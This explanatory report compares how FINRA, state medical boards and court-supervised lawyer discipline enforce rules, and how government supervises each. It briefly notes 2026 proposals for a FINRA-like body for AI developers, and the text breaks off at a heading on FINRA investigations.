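# Delegated enforcement in law, medicine and securities: how the bodies that discipline lawyers, doctors and brokers differ, and what they show about AI oversight

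## What are these bodies, and why are they allowed to punish people?

In delegated enforcement, government lets a private body, or members of the regulated group, investigate and punish breaches of binding rules. About thirty million American workers, roughly a fifth of the workforce, need a professional license to do their jobs, according to a rough estimate in *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2025). More than 1,700 state boards decide who may keep those licenses, and working members of the profession hold a majority of the seats on most of them.

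Delegated enforcement takes a different form for stockbrokers, doctors and lawyers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices brokerage firms and their brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A medical board in each state licenses and disciplines doctors. Each state's highest court is responsible for disciplining lawyers, and it acts either through its own office or through a state bar, an organization that every lawyer in the state must join. Only FINRA is legally a private body. The power to punish doctors and lawyers belongs to the state, though members of each profession largely exercise it.

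People who work on AI policy took up the comparison in 2026. AI developers know things about their models that no agency knows, the technology changes faster than statutes do, and a company that slows down for safety can lose customers to one that does not. Thomas (2026) argued in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a compulsory industry body under a federal supervisor would address these problems. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that by July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a plan for an AI regulator similar to FINRA. Le360 reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) that the companies would need a law even to set up such a body themselves, partly to avoid charges of collusion.

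### Voluntary codes, hired auditors and the power to exclude

A good deal of private standard-setting falls outside the definition because it is not binding and does not punish anyone. In medicine, for example, private specialty boards certify doctors in fields such as surgery and pediatrics, and 84% of licensed physicians hold a certificate, according to the *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (2025). FSMB is the Federation of State Medical Boards, the state boards' national association. Hospitals and insurers also have their own standards. Yet FSMB's *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States* explains that a doctor can legally practice without any specialty certificate. Only the state medical board can take away the legal right to treat patients.

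A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its own industry, and has statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) notes that voluntary codes lack those three features. A company that signs such a code can drop it when it becomes expensive. Congress has used SROs for securities, futures trading, the reliability of the electric grid and horse racing, according to the same paper. Nuclear power is a borderline case. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the industry created a self-regulatory body that has no government supervisor, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, watches the plants closely and keeps for itself the legal power to punish.

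Hired auditors are further from delegated enforcement than such industry bodies are. An auditor checks a company against rules that someone else wrote and reports the result. Someone else also imposes any penalty, and an unhappy client can usually find another auditor.

A brokerage firm has no such way out. Companies that want to list their shares can choose among stock exchanges, which are also SROs and have differing rules, but a broker-dealer (the legal term for a firm that trades securities for customers or on its own account) can register only with FINRA. Thomas states this as a rule for every brokerage firm. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, more cautiously calls participation practically indispensable for most broker-dealers; the duty to join applies to firms that deal with the public. Expulsion puts those firms out of business, which is why the Cato Institute, though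 generally skeptical of federal regulation, accepts that some of the growth in SEC control over FINRA was justified.

### FINRA: a private corporation with members who cannot leave

FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) describes FINRA as a private, not-for-profit membership organization that is "not part of the government", but its authority comes from federal law. Since 1934 the SEC has governed the securities markets through self-regulatory organizations (SROs). FINRA is registered with the SEC, which can approve, change or overrule much of what it does.

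*Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot*, by FINRA's chief economist (Sokobin, 2026), reports that FINRA had 3,184 member firms and 639,723 registered representatives at the end of 2025. Registered representatives are the brokers and other staff whom the firms must register. Of the firms, 2,832 were small (up to 150 registered people), 197 were mid-sized, and 155 were large (500 or more). Over half of the representatives, 331,802, were also registered as investment advisers, a business that FINRA does not police, so FINRA sees only part of what many of its registrants do for their customers.

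FINRA regulates firms as well as the people who work for them. Its rules cover how a firm supervises its employees, keeps records and guards against money laundering. It can fine or suspend either the firm or the person, order them to repay customers, or bar them permanently. When a broker cheats customers, FINRA can also punish the employer if it should have noticed. The professions mostly license individuals, and a medical board usually has no such power over a hospital. Christopher Duntsch, a neurosurgeon in Texas, maimed or killed dozens of spinal patients over fourteen months, and three Dallas hospitals that learned of the harm asked him to leave, as Allensworth and Gallagher recount. The state medical board could act against Duntsch's license but had no power to revoke the hospitals' licenses.

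FINRA gets its money mainly from regulatory fees on member firms. It also sells services to firms and the public, and does contract work for other regulators. Thomas puts its budget at $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

FINRA's board of governors has 22 to 25 seats, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), under rules that FINRA has proposed to change. One seat goes to the chief executive, ten go to the industry, and the rest go to public members, who come from outside the industry. In July 2026 the board had twelve public governors and ten industry governors, according to Thomas. With the chief executive, that made 23 governors, so the public members had a majority of one.

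Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, with three seats for small firms, one for mid-sized firms and three for large firms. Based on 2025 counts, each small-firm seat represents about 940 firms and each large-firm seat about 50, although a large firm employs far more brokers. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from candidates recommended by its nominating committee, so industry governors have a vote in choosing the public ones. Scott Curtis, the board's chair since 2025, was also chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, a large brokerage, when the committee nominated him for a large-firm seat in April 2026.

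A firm that dislikes the committee's choice can nominate its own candidate by petition. The petition needs signatures from 3% of the firms entitled to vote for the seat, which in April 2026 meant five large firms or 86 small ones. Governors serve three-year terms, generally no more than two in a row.

### Medical boards: state agencies run mostly by doctors

A medical board is part of state government. Every state has a Medical Practice Act, which defines the practice of medicine, sets the conditions for a license and gives a board the authority to enforce them. More than fifty boards license physicians with an MD, and some of these also cover osteopathic physicians, who hold a parallel medical degree, the DO. There are also fourteen separate osteopathic boards. Some boards are independent and keep all licensing and disciplinary powers. Others are part of a larger body, such as a health department,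 which may hold anywhere from a few to most of those powers.

According to the FSMB's *About Physician Discipline*, boards can reprimand or fine a doctor, order further training, or restrict, suspend or revoke a license. In its guide, the FSMB calls the practice of medicine a privilege that the people of a state grant through their legislature. On that view, the state may attach conditions to the privilege and withdraw it when a doctor breaks them. But Allensworth and Gallagher point out that the law treats a license as property once a doctor holds it, so a board must give the doctor notice and a hearing before taking it away. In an emergency, the board can suspend the license first and hold the hearing afterwards.

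At the end of 2024, 1,082,187 doctors held a total of 1,671,477 active, full licenses in the states and the District of Columbia. About a quarter of doctors are licensed in more than one state, but each board controls only the licenses it issues. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) alerts a board when another state has disciplined one of its doctors, but it cannot discipline anyone itself.

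The governor appoints the members of most medical boards, often after consulting the state's medical association. Most members are volunteers who fit board work around their own practices. They are reimbursed for travel and perhaps receive a modest daily payment. North Carolina's board has eight physicians, a physician assistant, a nurse practitioner and three members of the public, according to the North Carolina Medical Board's *About the Board*. The governor appoints eleven of the thirteen members and the legislature appoints the other two.

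Three public members out of thirteen is a fairly ordinary share. Wojcieszak (2021), in *Consumer background and composition on state medical boards*, found that public members hold at least a quarter of the votes on nearly half of the boards. More than half of all public members had no measurable medical background. Allensworth and Gallagher observe that public members typically have no experience of regulation either, and that their influence is often weak as a result. They describe licensing boards in general as "governmental in name only". In an ordinary agency, officials make the decisions after listening to industry experts, whereas at a licensing board the decisions are made by working professionals who come in for a few days each quarter and are advised by staff and lawyers.

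Doctors pay for the medical boards through license and registration fees, but in most states the legislature determines how much money the board has. A board may therefore need legislators' permission to spend the fees it collects.

### Lawyers: the courts, their offices and the compulsory bars

The judicial branch holds the power to punish lawyers. As *State Court Diversity and Attorney Discipline* describes, state supreme courts are the final authority on lawyers' conduct, and they generally oversee an office that takes in complaints, investigates them and decides some of them. Courts traditionally have this power because lawyers are officers of the court, and a court that admits people to practice before it can also bar them.

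The arrangements below the court vary considerably by state. California and Texas, with about 181,000 and 100,000 active lawyers, have compulsory state bars with a role in discipline. New York, with about 190,000, has no compulsory bar. Its mid-level appellate courts and the committees under them hold the power to discipline, which is unusual. Like FINRA, a compulsory bar has members who must join and pay, but it exercises the court's power, and the court can take the work back. In most states, lawyers pay for discipline through bar dues or annual registration fees.

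The American Bar Association (ABA) is a private association with voluntary membership, and it does not discipline lawyers. It writes model rules of conduct, which have no force in a state until that state's court or other authority adopts them, usually with changes.

The United States had 1.37 million active lawyers in 2025, according to the ABA Journal's *Number of US lawyers increases for first time since 2020* (2025). The figure comes from the ABA's *National Lawyer Population Survey* (2025), which relies on reports from state licensing bodies. An earlier series from the American Bar Foundation weighted its data to correct for lawyers who appeared on more than one list, so the two series do not measure quite the same thing.

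Lawyer discipline has no single board equivalent to FINRA's governors or a medical board. Justices, who are themselves lawyers, sit at the top, and lawyers usually hold most of the seats on the panels below them, often beside a public member or two. Allensworth and Gallagher regard this system as even more self-regulatory than medical discipline. That seems odd because a branch of government runs the whole system, but it follows if self-regulation is judged by who makes the decisions instead of who owns the institution.

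| | FINRA | Medical boards | Lawyer discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Private non-profit corporation | State agency | State's highest court, acting through its own office or a compulsory bar |
| Who comes under it | Brokerage firms that deal with the public, and their brokers | Individual doctors, state by state | Individual lawyers, state by state |
| Size | 3,184 firms and 639,723 brokers (2025) | 1,082,187 doctors (2024) | 1.37 million lawyers (2025) |
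| Who pays | Mostly member firms | Doctors, within budgets that legislatures mostly set | Mostly lawyers |
| Who governs | Ten industry governors, a slightly larger number of public ones, and the chief executive | Mostly doctors, with a minority of public members | Judges, with panels made up mostly of lawyers |

### Why governments do it

The usual defense of these bodies is that people who do the work can see things a civil servant would miss when judging whether a trade was unsuitable for the customer or an operation fell below the standard of care. FINRA likewise argues that contact with firms, investors and others lets it adapt its oversight quickly to changing markets, and makes its regulation "stronger" and "more informed". An SRO can also revise a rule in months, and a minor one at once, while a legislature might take years. Finally, industry fees spare taxpayers the expense, and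 a private body can pay market salaries that civil service rules forbid.

An industry of competing firms benefits in another way. Rivals who agree among themselves on how to behave risk breaking antitrust law, and a firm that holds itself to a higher standard alone may lose business. A statute that compels all of them to join one body removes both problems. Thomas adds that the SEC has compared SROs with other designs and consistently found that their expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh their weaknesses. The SEC knows the system better than anyone, but it would have to find the staff and money if FINRA disappeared, which is a reason not to treat its verdict as neutral.

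SROs can act quickly and pay good salaries because they are exempt from civil service pay, yearly budgets and the ordinary procedure for making federal rules. Congress could give a government agency the same exemptions. Thomas, who favors the SRO model, concedes this but replies that Congress has never done so, though it has repeatedly combined these features in SROs. That is a fair point about what is politically possible, but it means the case for FINRA rests partly on what Congress tends to do and only partly on any advantage of letting an industry police itself.

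Practitioners run the medical boards, but the boards have few of FINRA's other advantages, since their members are volunteers and legislatures mostly control their budgets. Their remaining advantage is expertise, which critics have good grounds to question. A doctor's training helps most in cases about competence, and these are surprisingly rare at licensing boards, according to Allensworth and Gallagher. Many cases concern drug dealing, fraud or sexual misconduct. Judging them takes skill at weighing evidence and choosing a sanction, which medical school does not teach. One new member of the Tennessee board led the deliberations in a case on his second day, after a two-hour orientation. He had no copy of the statutes or rules he was supposed to apply, and nobody had told him which penalties were available.

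This criticism mostly doesn't apply to lawyers, who know procedure and are used to people trying to get around rules. If a lack of legal skill explains much of medical boards' leniency, lawyers should discipline one another more harshly than doctors do. Allensworth and Gallagher find some evidence that they do, though they think lawyers are still not harsh enough.

### What can go wrong

The oldest worry is that people go easy on their colleagues. A doctor on a board knows that every practice has bad days and may see himself in the accused. He may also want to protect the profession's independence from second-guessing by outsiders. Both motives are easy to understand when the case involves an honest mistake. Leniency toward a predator is harder to explain, because his continued practice damages the profession's reputation and one might expect his colleagues to expel him readily. Allensworth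 and Gallagher acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that the impulse to protect a colleague may be stronger than the fear for reputation.

A board can be lenient for financial reasons even if its members feel no sympathy for the professionals they discipline. Allensworth and Gallagher argue that professionals on a board have an interest in keeping license fees low, and that low fees mean few investigators. This explanation fits less well where the legislature sets the budget, since the board may want more money and not get it.

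Brokerage firms have different incentives because they compete with one another. Thomas, writing about AI companies, argues that members of an SRO want their rivals to face scrutiny because each rule costs some firms more than others. The same should be true of brokers when only some firms engage in the misconduct, but not when a practice benefits all of them. In the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, researchers noticed that dealers on Nasdaq avoided quoting many stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and the dealers' profits high. Since all the dealers benefited, none had a reason to complain. The SEC later required more varied boards, with seats for the public.

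Regulators call the general problem capture, which means that a regulator serves those it regulates instead of the public. Capture happens in government agencies too, as defenders of SROs rightly point out. But an SRO gives the industry influence by design, through a fixed number of seats and votes. This makes the influence easier to see and limit, but also permanent.

These bodies can also exclude competitors, which is the opposite fault to leniency. A licensing board decides who may enter the profession, what counts as practicing it, and whom to punish, so its members can be strict with newcomers, who would compete with them, and gentle with people already inside. In an SRO, established firms may write rules that only they can afford to follow. Sokobin's figures on brokerages are at least compatible with this. The number of small firms fell from 3,048 to 2,832 between 2021 and 2025, while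 the number of mid-sized firms grew from 185 to 197. Sokobin lists regulatory costs among the likely causes of concentration, along with competitive pressure, the savings that large firms make on technology, and the difficulty of finding successors for retiring owners. We can't separate the effects of these causes using the totals alone. In the latest count, 98 new firms still joined, all of them small, while 163 firms left.

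## What can the government approve, change or overrule in each system?

A supervisor can correct a lenient or self-serving body by approving its rules, choosing the people who make its decisions, controlling its money, reviewing its punishments, or acting itself. The SEC has strong powers over FINRA's rules and punishments, but it appoints nobody there and does not set its budget. State governments have more control over who sits on a medical board and how much it can spend, but someone outside the board usually reviews an individual decision only if the doctor goes to court. A state's highest court has nearly all of these powers over lawyer discipline, though its judges have much other work.

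### How the SEC's control grew

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let the stock exchanges largely govern themselves and gave the SEC powers to use if they failed to. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", as the Cato Institute recounts. In 1938 the Maloney Act extended this approach to the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade directly with customers and one another instead of on an exchange. The National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, was formed under that law.

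In 1975 Congress rewrote Section 19 of the 1934 Act because it had seen gaps in the exchanges' performance and wanted closer supervision. The section had covered only the SEC's powers over exchanges and securities. The new version covered the registration, duties and oversight of all SROs, according to notes to the U.S. Code reprinted by CustomsMobile. The SEC now had to approve more of the SROs' rules and could review more of their disciplinary decisions. It also gained more power to change their rules and to enforce federal law directly.

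FINRA still drafts its own rules and brings its own cases, and under the present Section 19 a new rule can take effect simply because the SEC missed a deadline. The Cato Institute therefore overstates FINRA's loss of independence when it argues that close federal supervision effectively turns a private regulator into a federal agency, which it calls the federalization of self-regulation.

### Approving the rules

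FINRA's authority begins with registration. Under the U.S. Code's *Registered securities associations*, an association of brokers and dealers applies to the SEC, which must register it if it meets the legal requirements. Section 19, titled *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* in the U.S. Code, governs almost everything the association does with its rules.

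When FINRA wants to add, change or delete a rule, it files the text and a short explanation with the SEC. The SEC publishes the proposal and takes comments. It has 45 days from publication to approve the proposal, reject it, or open formal proceedings on whether to reject it. It can take another 45 days if it gives reasons or FINRA agrees. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If it misses a deadline, the proposal counts as approved.

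The SEC must approve a rule that FINRA proposes if the SEC finds it consistent with the Act and SEC regulations, and must otherwise reject it. So the SEC can't turn down a lawful rule just because it would have preferred a different one. Some changes, including new fees, interpretations of existing rules and purely administrative matters, take effect as soon as FINRA files them. The SEC then has 60 days to suspend the change, and if it does, it must open proceedings.

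The SEC can also change FINRA's rules against FINRA's wishes. It has to publish the new text with its reasons, let people argue in person as well as in writing, and explain its decision. The amendment then legally counts as FINRA's rule, not the SEC's, and FINRA has to enforce it.

Medical boards have no equivalent of the SEC checking each rule. The legislature has already made the most important rules in the Medical Practice Act, and it can change them whenever it has the votes. Boards fill in the details with regulations, usually after the same notice and comment that other state agencies must provide. In many states a legislative committee or a central office also reviews new regulations. But these reviewers deal with every agency in the state, and they mostly look at whether a board has stayed within its legal authority. They are less likely than the SEC's staff to notice that a technical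 rule happens to suit the profession. (Antitrust law gives states a separate reason to look more closely at boards run by practitioners.)

For lawyers, the state's highest court issues the rules of conduct. A bar committee may write the first draft, often from an ABA model. Legislatures have a limited role because courts in many states regard the regulation of lawyers as part of the judicial power, which a statute may support but not take over. California is a mixed case. The State Bar of California's *Opposition to Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), a comment on a federal proposal, describes the bar as a constitutional entity within the judicial article of the state constitution, but the legislature has passed detailed statutes on how the bar must operate.

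### Choosing the people who decide

The SEC influences the choice of FINRA's governors only indirectly. FINRA's rules set the number of industry and public seats, so the SEC must approve any change to the balance and could impose one itself. It can also remove a governor or officer, but only if it finds, after a hearing, that the person willfully broke the law or FINRA's rules, willfully abused the office, or, without a reasonable excuse, failed to enforce the rules. Generally voting for lighter regulation is not grounds for removal.

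A state governor has more direct control over a medical board, and can replace most of it within a few years by declining to reappoint members. Removing a member before the term ends usually requires a cause such as neglect of duty. The practice act reserves most of the seats for doctors, so a governor who thinks the board is too lenient can appoint stricter doctors but can't give non-doctors a majority unless the legislature changes the law.

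In lawyer discipline, the highest court commonly appoints the members of the central disciplinary board, and often the chief disciplinary lawyer too. Voters, governors or legislatures choose that court's judges, depending on the state, so elected politics still affects discipline indirectly. The people who hear cases below the court need not be judges. In Washington, D.C., none of the nine members of the Board on Professional Responsibility is a judge.

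### Controlling the money

FINRA can raise its fees by filing the change with the SEC, which can suspend the increase and, after proceedings, reject it. Because fees fund FINRA, Congress can't weaken its enforcement by cutting appropriations, as it can with the SEC. Section 19 does not require SEC approval of FINRA's budget, so the SEC has no simple way to make FINRA hire more investigators. It would have to argue that FINRA was failing in its legal duty to enforce the rules, which is a much more serious accusation than being short of staff.

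Legislatures decide how much most medical boards spend, which the SEC can't do directly for the body that disciplines brokers. This gives legislatures a lot of influence over the boards but not precise control. A larger budget may pay for more investigators, but it doesn't ensure that board members will impose heavier penalties on the doctors the investigators catch. A legislature can also weaken a board by keeping its budget the same while complaints and costs rise.

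A state's highest court usually sets or approves the fees that pay for lawyer discipline. In California, however, the legislature authorizes most of the bar's annual fee, which gives the elected branches more influence. In 1997 Governor Pete Wilson vetoed the fee bill, and the bar had to lay off most of its staff the next year. The veto interrupted discipline for months, until the state supreme court ordered lawyers to pay a special fee to fund it, which the court could do without the agreement of the legislature or the governor.

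### Reviewing punishments, and the problem of leniency

FINRA must notify the SEC of every final penalty it imposes. The punished firm or broker has thirty days to ask the SEC for a review, and the SEC can also start one on its own initiative. The penalty stays in force during the review unless the SEC suspends it. Expulsion may be an exception, because a federal appeals court concluded in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits.

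On review, the SEC asks whether the person did what FINRA found, whether the conduct broke the rules that FINRA cited, and whether those rules and FINRA's use of them fit the purposes of the Act. If any answer is no, the SEC must set the penalty aside. Even if every answer is yes, it can cancel or reduce a penalty that is excessive or oppressive, or that restricts competition more than the Act requires.

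Section 19 does not allow the SEC to increase a penalty on review. FINRA must notify the SEC when it imposes a penalty or refuses membership or access, but not when it drops a case. If FINRA investigates a broker and decides to do nothing, the SEC has no order to review and a cheated customer has nothing to appeal.

The SEC can still bring its own case against the broker. After a hearing, it can suspend a firm from FINRA for up to twelve months or expel it, and suspend or bar an individual. It can generally do this only for a willful violation of the federal securities laws or of certain other rules listed in Section 19, which do not include FINRA's own rules. If a broker has broken only a FINRA rule and FINRA has taken no action, the SEC's remedy under Section 19 is against FINRA, for failing to enforce the rule.

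Doctors can challenge a medical board's decision in state court. The court usually reviews whether the board followed the law and had enough evidence, and it gives the board considerable discretion over the penalty. A patient who made the complaint normally can't appeal a dismissal or a light penalty to a court, though some boards will reconsider if asked. The governor who appointed the board ordinarily can't reverse its decision either. A patient may sue for malpractice and a prosecutor may bring criminal charges, but neither case ordinarily decides by itself whether the doctor keeps the license.

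The courts that discipline lawyers are better placed to correct leniency. They make the final decision on serious penalties, and they can generally disbar a lawyer even if the panel below recommended only a suspension. A medical board's reviewers can seldom increase a penalty, and the SEC cannot do so when it reviews a FINRA penalty. But the disciplinary office closes most complaints against lawyers before they reach a court. The California bar handles about 21,000 complaints a year, according to Davis Vanguard's *Critics Warn DOJ Rule Could Weaken Accountability for Federal Prosecutors* (2026). Even if every complainant could ask for review, the seven justices of the state supreme court could examine only a small fraction of the dismissals.

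The imbalance is partly deliberate. Someone who could lose their livelihood has a strong claim to a hearing and an appeal, and prosecutors in ordinary criminal cases also have wide freedom to drop charges. The imbalance matters more in professional discipline than in criminal cases because colleagues or competitors of the accused may have helped make the decision. A supervisor can learn a lot about severe decisions from appeals by the people punished, but almost nothing about lenient ones, which it has to find by inspecting closed files.

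### Inspecting the body and acting in its place

The SEC has that kind of access to FINRA. Its staff inspect FINRA's records and programs under Section 17 of the *Securities Exchange Act of 1934*, which covers examinations of exchanges, their members and others. An inspector can look at cases that FINRA closed without action and ask why. The inspections can't reopen every poor decision, but they let the SEC find patterns that no appeal would reveal.

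Medical boards face less regular scrutiny. Many states have sunset laws, under which a board expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Texas and California are among those that apply them to their medical boards. Before a renewal, legislative staff study the board's performance, and the legislature can attach changes to the renewal bill. State auditors sometimes examine boards too. A review can be thorough, but years may pass before the next one, and few legislators would let a state go without a medical board.

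In lawyer discipline, the court depends largely on information from its own disciplinary office. Some states add an outside check. California's state auditor, for example, regularly audits the state bar's performance. But no national agency inspects lawyer discipline or medical boards the way the SEC inspects FINRA.

If an inspection finds a serious failure, the SEC can punish FINRA itself. If FINRA fails, without reasonable justification, to enforce the securities laws or its own rules, the SEC can censure it, limit its activities, suspend its registration for up to twelve months or revoke it. The SEC sanctioned FINRA's predecessor in 1996. Revocation is hard to imagine, because the SEC would suddenly have to police more than 3,000 firms. A milder option is to relieve an SRO of particular enforcement duties.

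A state's highest court can more easily take back the work of disciplining lawyers. It can replace the people in charge or move discipline into a separate office by changing its own rules, though in some states it may need the legislature's cooperation. The legislature can move a medical board's disciplinary powers to a health department, but it has to pass a law.

### Taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail

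The SEC is now trying to take back a task it once gave to the SROs. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of trading across the American securities markets, which investigators use to look for insider trading and manipulation. The SEC ordered its creation after the "flash crash" of 2010, when stock indexes briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes, according to CNA. The SEC's Rule 613 required the exchanges and FINRA to build and run the database together. 29 SROs now own it, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

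The system works, but it has cost far more than the SEC estimated in 2016, partly because trading grew more than expected, according to the SEC's *Seeking Public Input on the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). SEC Chairman Paul Atkins put the operating cost at nearly $250 million a year before recent cuts of over $100 million. The exchanges and brokers also disagreed about who should pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 funding plan, mainly because the agency had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. A temporary plan now splits the cost of each transaction equally among the SRO, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

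On November 20, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to repeal Rule 613 and take direct control. SROs and brokers would report substantially the same information as before, but to the SEC or a contractor it chooses. The SEC would pay its own costs from congressional appropriations. Brokers and their customers would probably still bear much of the expense, because the SEC recovers its appropriations through fees on the SROs, which tend to pass them on. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

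This is a real transfer of power to the government, but the SEC's complaints concern costs, funding and the difficulty of running a system through 29 owners, not how strictly FINRA disciplines brokers. FINRA and the exchanges would keep their access to the data and their enforcement duties. The brokers' trade group, SIFMA, also argued for the change in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, saying that the present arrangement had led to insular decisions and large cost overruns. A supervisor can take over a shared database fairly easily when the regulated firms are asking it to, but taking over discipline from an unwilling industry would be harder.

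### The Justice Department's challenge to the state bars

Federal prosecutors practice under state licenses, so a state court can disbar them for what they do in office. In 2026 the Justice Department tried to limit that power through a new regulation and the courts.

The regulation proposed in the Federal Register (2026) on March 5 would give the attorney general the right to review any complaint about a current or former Justice Department lawyer's official work before the state bar does. The department would ask the bar to suspend its investigation and would tell its own staff not to give the bar any non-public information in the meantime. If the bar refused, the department would take "appropriate action" to stop it from interfering. If the department found a violation, the bar could then impose its own penalty, including disbarment. The proposal is less clear about what the bar could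 do if the department found no violation.

The department argues that political activists are using bar complaints to punish government lawyers for unpopular policies, and that fear of discipline could make those lawyers timid. It also has privileged information that a bar can't see. It adds that most bars already wait for its internal investigation and then take no further action. But if that's true, bars pose little threat to most government lawyers, which weakens the argument for a new rule.

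The legal dispute is over how to read the McDade-Murtha Amendment of 1998, which requires government lawyers to follow state ethics rules "to the same extent and in the same manner" as other lawyers. The department reads this as covering the content of the rules, which leaves the attorney general free to decide how to enforce them. Its critics see a separate procedure for federal lawyers as the kind of special treatment that Congress ruled out. In its own 1999 regulation, the department recognized that its lawyers answered principally to the states that licensed them and the courts where they appeared, but it also noted that the amendment did not address enforcement.

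WKNO's *DOJ wants to shield its lawyers from outside scrutiny* (2026) reports that earlier administrations of both parties had tried to exempt prosecutors from some state ethics rules. This time opponents included 22 state attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes U.S. DOJ Exclusive Authority* (2026). The State Bar of California pointed out that the Justice Department can dismiss a lawyer but can't take away a license, and that witnesses forget things while an outside investigation is on hold.

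The department's internal office may also be too small to complete first reviews quickly. It had a full-time staff of 18 and received 2,081 misconduct complaints in the 2026 fiscal year, up from 1,346 two years earlier, according to CBS News' *Professional misconduct complaints against DOJ officials have increased by more than 50%*. It opened only 33 inquiries that year, but this doesn't prove neglect, because many complaints may have needed no more than a quick look. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

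In May the department also sued the disciplinary authorities in Washington, D.C., according to AP's *In new lawsuit, Justice Department challenges efforts to sanction Trump administration lawyers* (2026). The department wants to stop the case against Jeffrey Clark, a former senior official who took part in legal efforts to overturn the 2020 election. A disciplinary panel had recommended that Clark lose his license. The department argues that local bodies have no authority to judge whether a federal lawyer's official acts are constitutional. Attorneys general from 20 states oppose the suit, according to Law360's *AGs Say DOJ Suit Would 'Upend' Atty Discipline System*, and in August the two sides were still arguing about whether the court should dismiss it.

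A related case went against the department on November 24. The D.C. disciplinary office had charged Ed Martin over a letter he wrote as interim U.S. attorney, threatening not to hire Georgetown law students unless the school dropped its diversity programs. Martin tried to move the case to federal court under a law that lets federal officials move cases out of state court. Judge Christopher Cooper sent it back because the D.C. disciplinary board is not a court, according to Raw Story's *MAGA ex-prosecutor's bid to evade bar charges blows up* (2026). But Cooper called the worry about local interference with federal prosecutors "well taken" and said he would urge the board to consider Martin's claim of immunity early. The ruling decides only where the case will be heard, and Martin is likely to appeal.

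The department wants a government official to have more control over discipline, but that official also heads the office where the accused lawyers work or used to work. A supervisor in that position has their own reasons to be lenient, much as a board of colleagues does.

The table compares who holds each of the five powers, with an added row on leniency.

| Power | FINRA | Medical boards | Lawyer discipline |
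|---|---|---|---|
| Approving rules | SEC approves most changes and can amend rules itself | Legislature writes the practice act; many states review board regulations | Highest court adopts the rules |
| Choosing decision-makers | SEC appoints nobody; it can remove governors for serious misconduct | Governor appoints most members, within seats mostly reserved for doctors | Court commonly appoints the central board |
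| Controlling money | FINRA sets its budget; SEC can suspend and reject fee changes | Legislature controls spending in most states | Court usually sets or approves fees; a few legislatures have a say |
| Reviewing punishments | SEC can uphold, reduce or cancel them | State courts review them if the doctor appeals | Highest court makes the final decision on serious penalties |
| Acting when the body fails | SEC can bring its own cases, sanction FINRA or take over tasks | Legislature can restructure the board or refuse to renew it | Court can reorganize discipline or take it back |
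| Correcting leniency | SEC can't raise a penalty on review, but can inspect FINRA and prosecute brokers for willful breaches of federal law | Usually nobody in the individual case; audits and legislative reviews may find patterns | Court can impose a harsher penalty, but rarely sees dismissed complaints |

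## How does a complaint become a punishment in each system?

FINRA sends examiners into brokerage firms whether or not anyone has complained. Medical boards and the offices that discipline lawyers mostly wait for someone to report a problem. This puts them at a disadvantage, because many victims of professional misconduct never realize anything has gone wrong.

### How a breach comes to light

FINRA inspects about 1,000 firms a year, roughly a third of its members, according to *Strengthening Our Exam Program Through Innovation and Transparency* by Reese, its head of examinations. A new firm generally gets its first examination within six months of joining. After that, the interval depends on how risky the firm looks, which FINRA judges under eleven broad headings. In 2026 FINRA extended the longest interval from four years to six for some lower-risk firms, though it keeps monitoring them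 in between. It also began telling firms in which quarter to expect a scheduled examination, which helps them prepare but also gives dishonest firms time to hide problems.

Between examinations, FINRA's surveillance software scans trading data for suspicious patterns. Each year, staff also review about 70,000 advertisements and other firm communications and send up to 9,000 notices telling firms to make revisions, according to a progress report by FINRA (2026). Customers, anonymous tipsters and other regulators also report misconduct. But most cases that reach the enforcement lawyers come from FINRA's other departments, such as examinations and surveillance, according to *Enforcement*, FINRA's description of its procedure. Some of those cases will have started with a complaint.

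Medical boards receive complaints from patients, hospitals, other health professionals, government agencies and other boards. The FSMB notes that some boards also investigate automatically when a doctor reaches a certain number of malpractice settlements within a set period. Otherwise, a case usually depends on a patient who recognizes that the care was bad, knows that the board exists and is willing to go through an investigation. Someone who buys an illegal prescription has no reason to complain.

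Lawyer discipline depends on complaints in much the same way, with a few exceptions. Massachusetts lawyers must keep client money at banks that have agreed to report bounced checks to the disciplinary authorities. Arizona checks how lawyers manage their practices before anything goes wrong, according to The Practice's *After the Complaint* (2026). Mississippi's chief disciplinary lawyer would like to do the same but doesn't have the staff. In a 2023 ABA survey, states' spending on discipline ranged from under $100 per lawyer in Ohio and South Dakota to over $400 in California and Hawaii.

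Money explains only part of the difference. Brokerage firms must keep detailed records of trades and messages, so an examiner can check the work of many brokers in one visit. A medical board that wanted to inspect doctors routinely would have to visit thousands of separate clinics and would need experts to judge the treatment in each file.

### How FINRA investigates and settles

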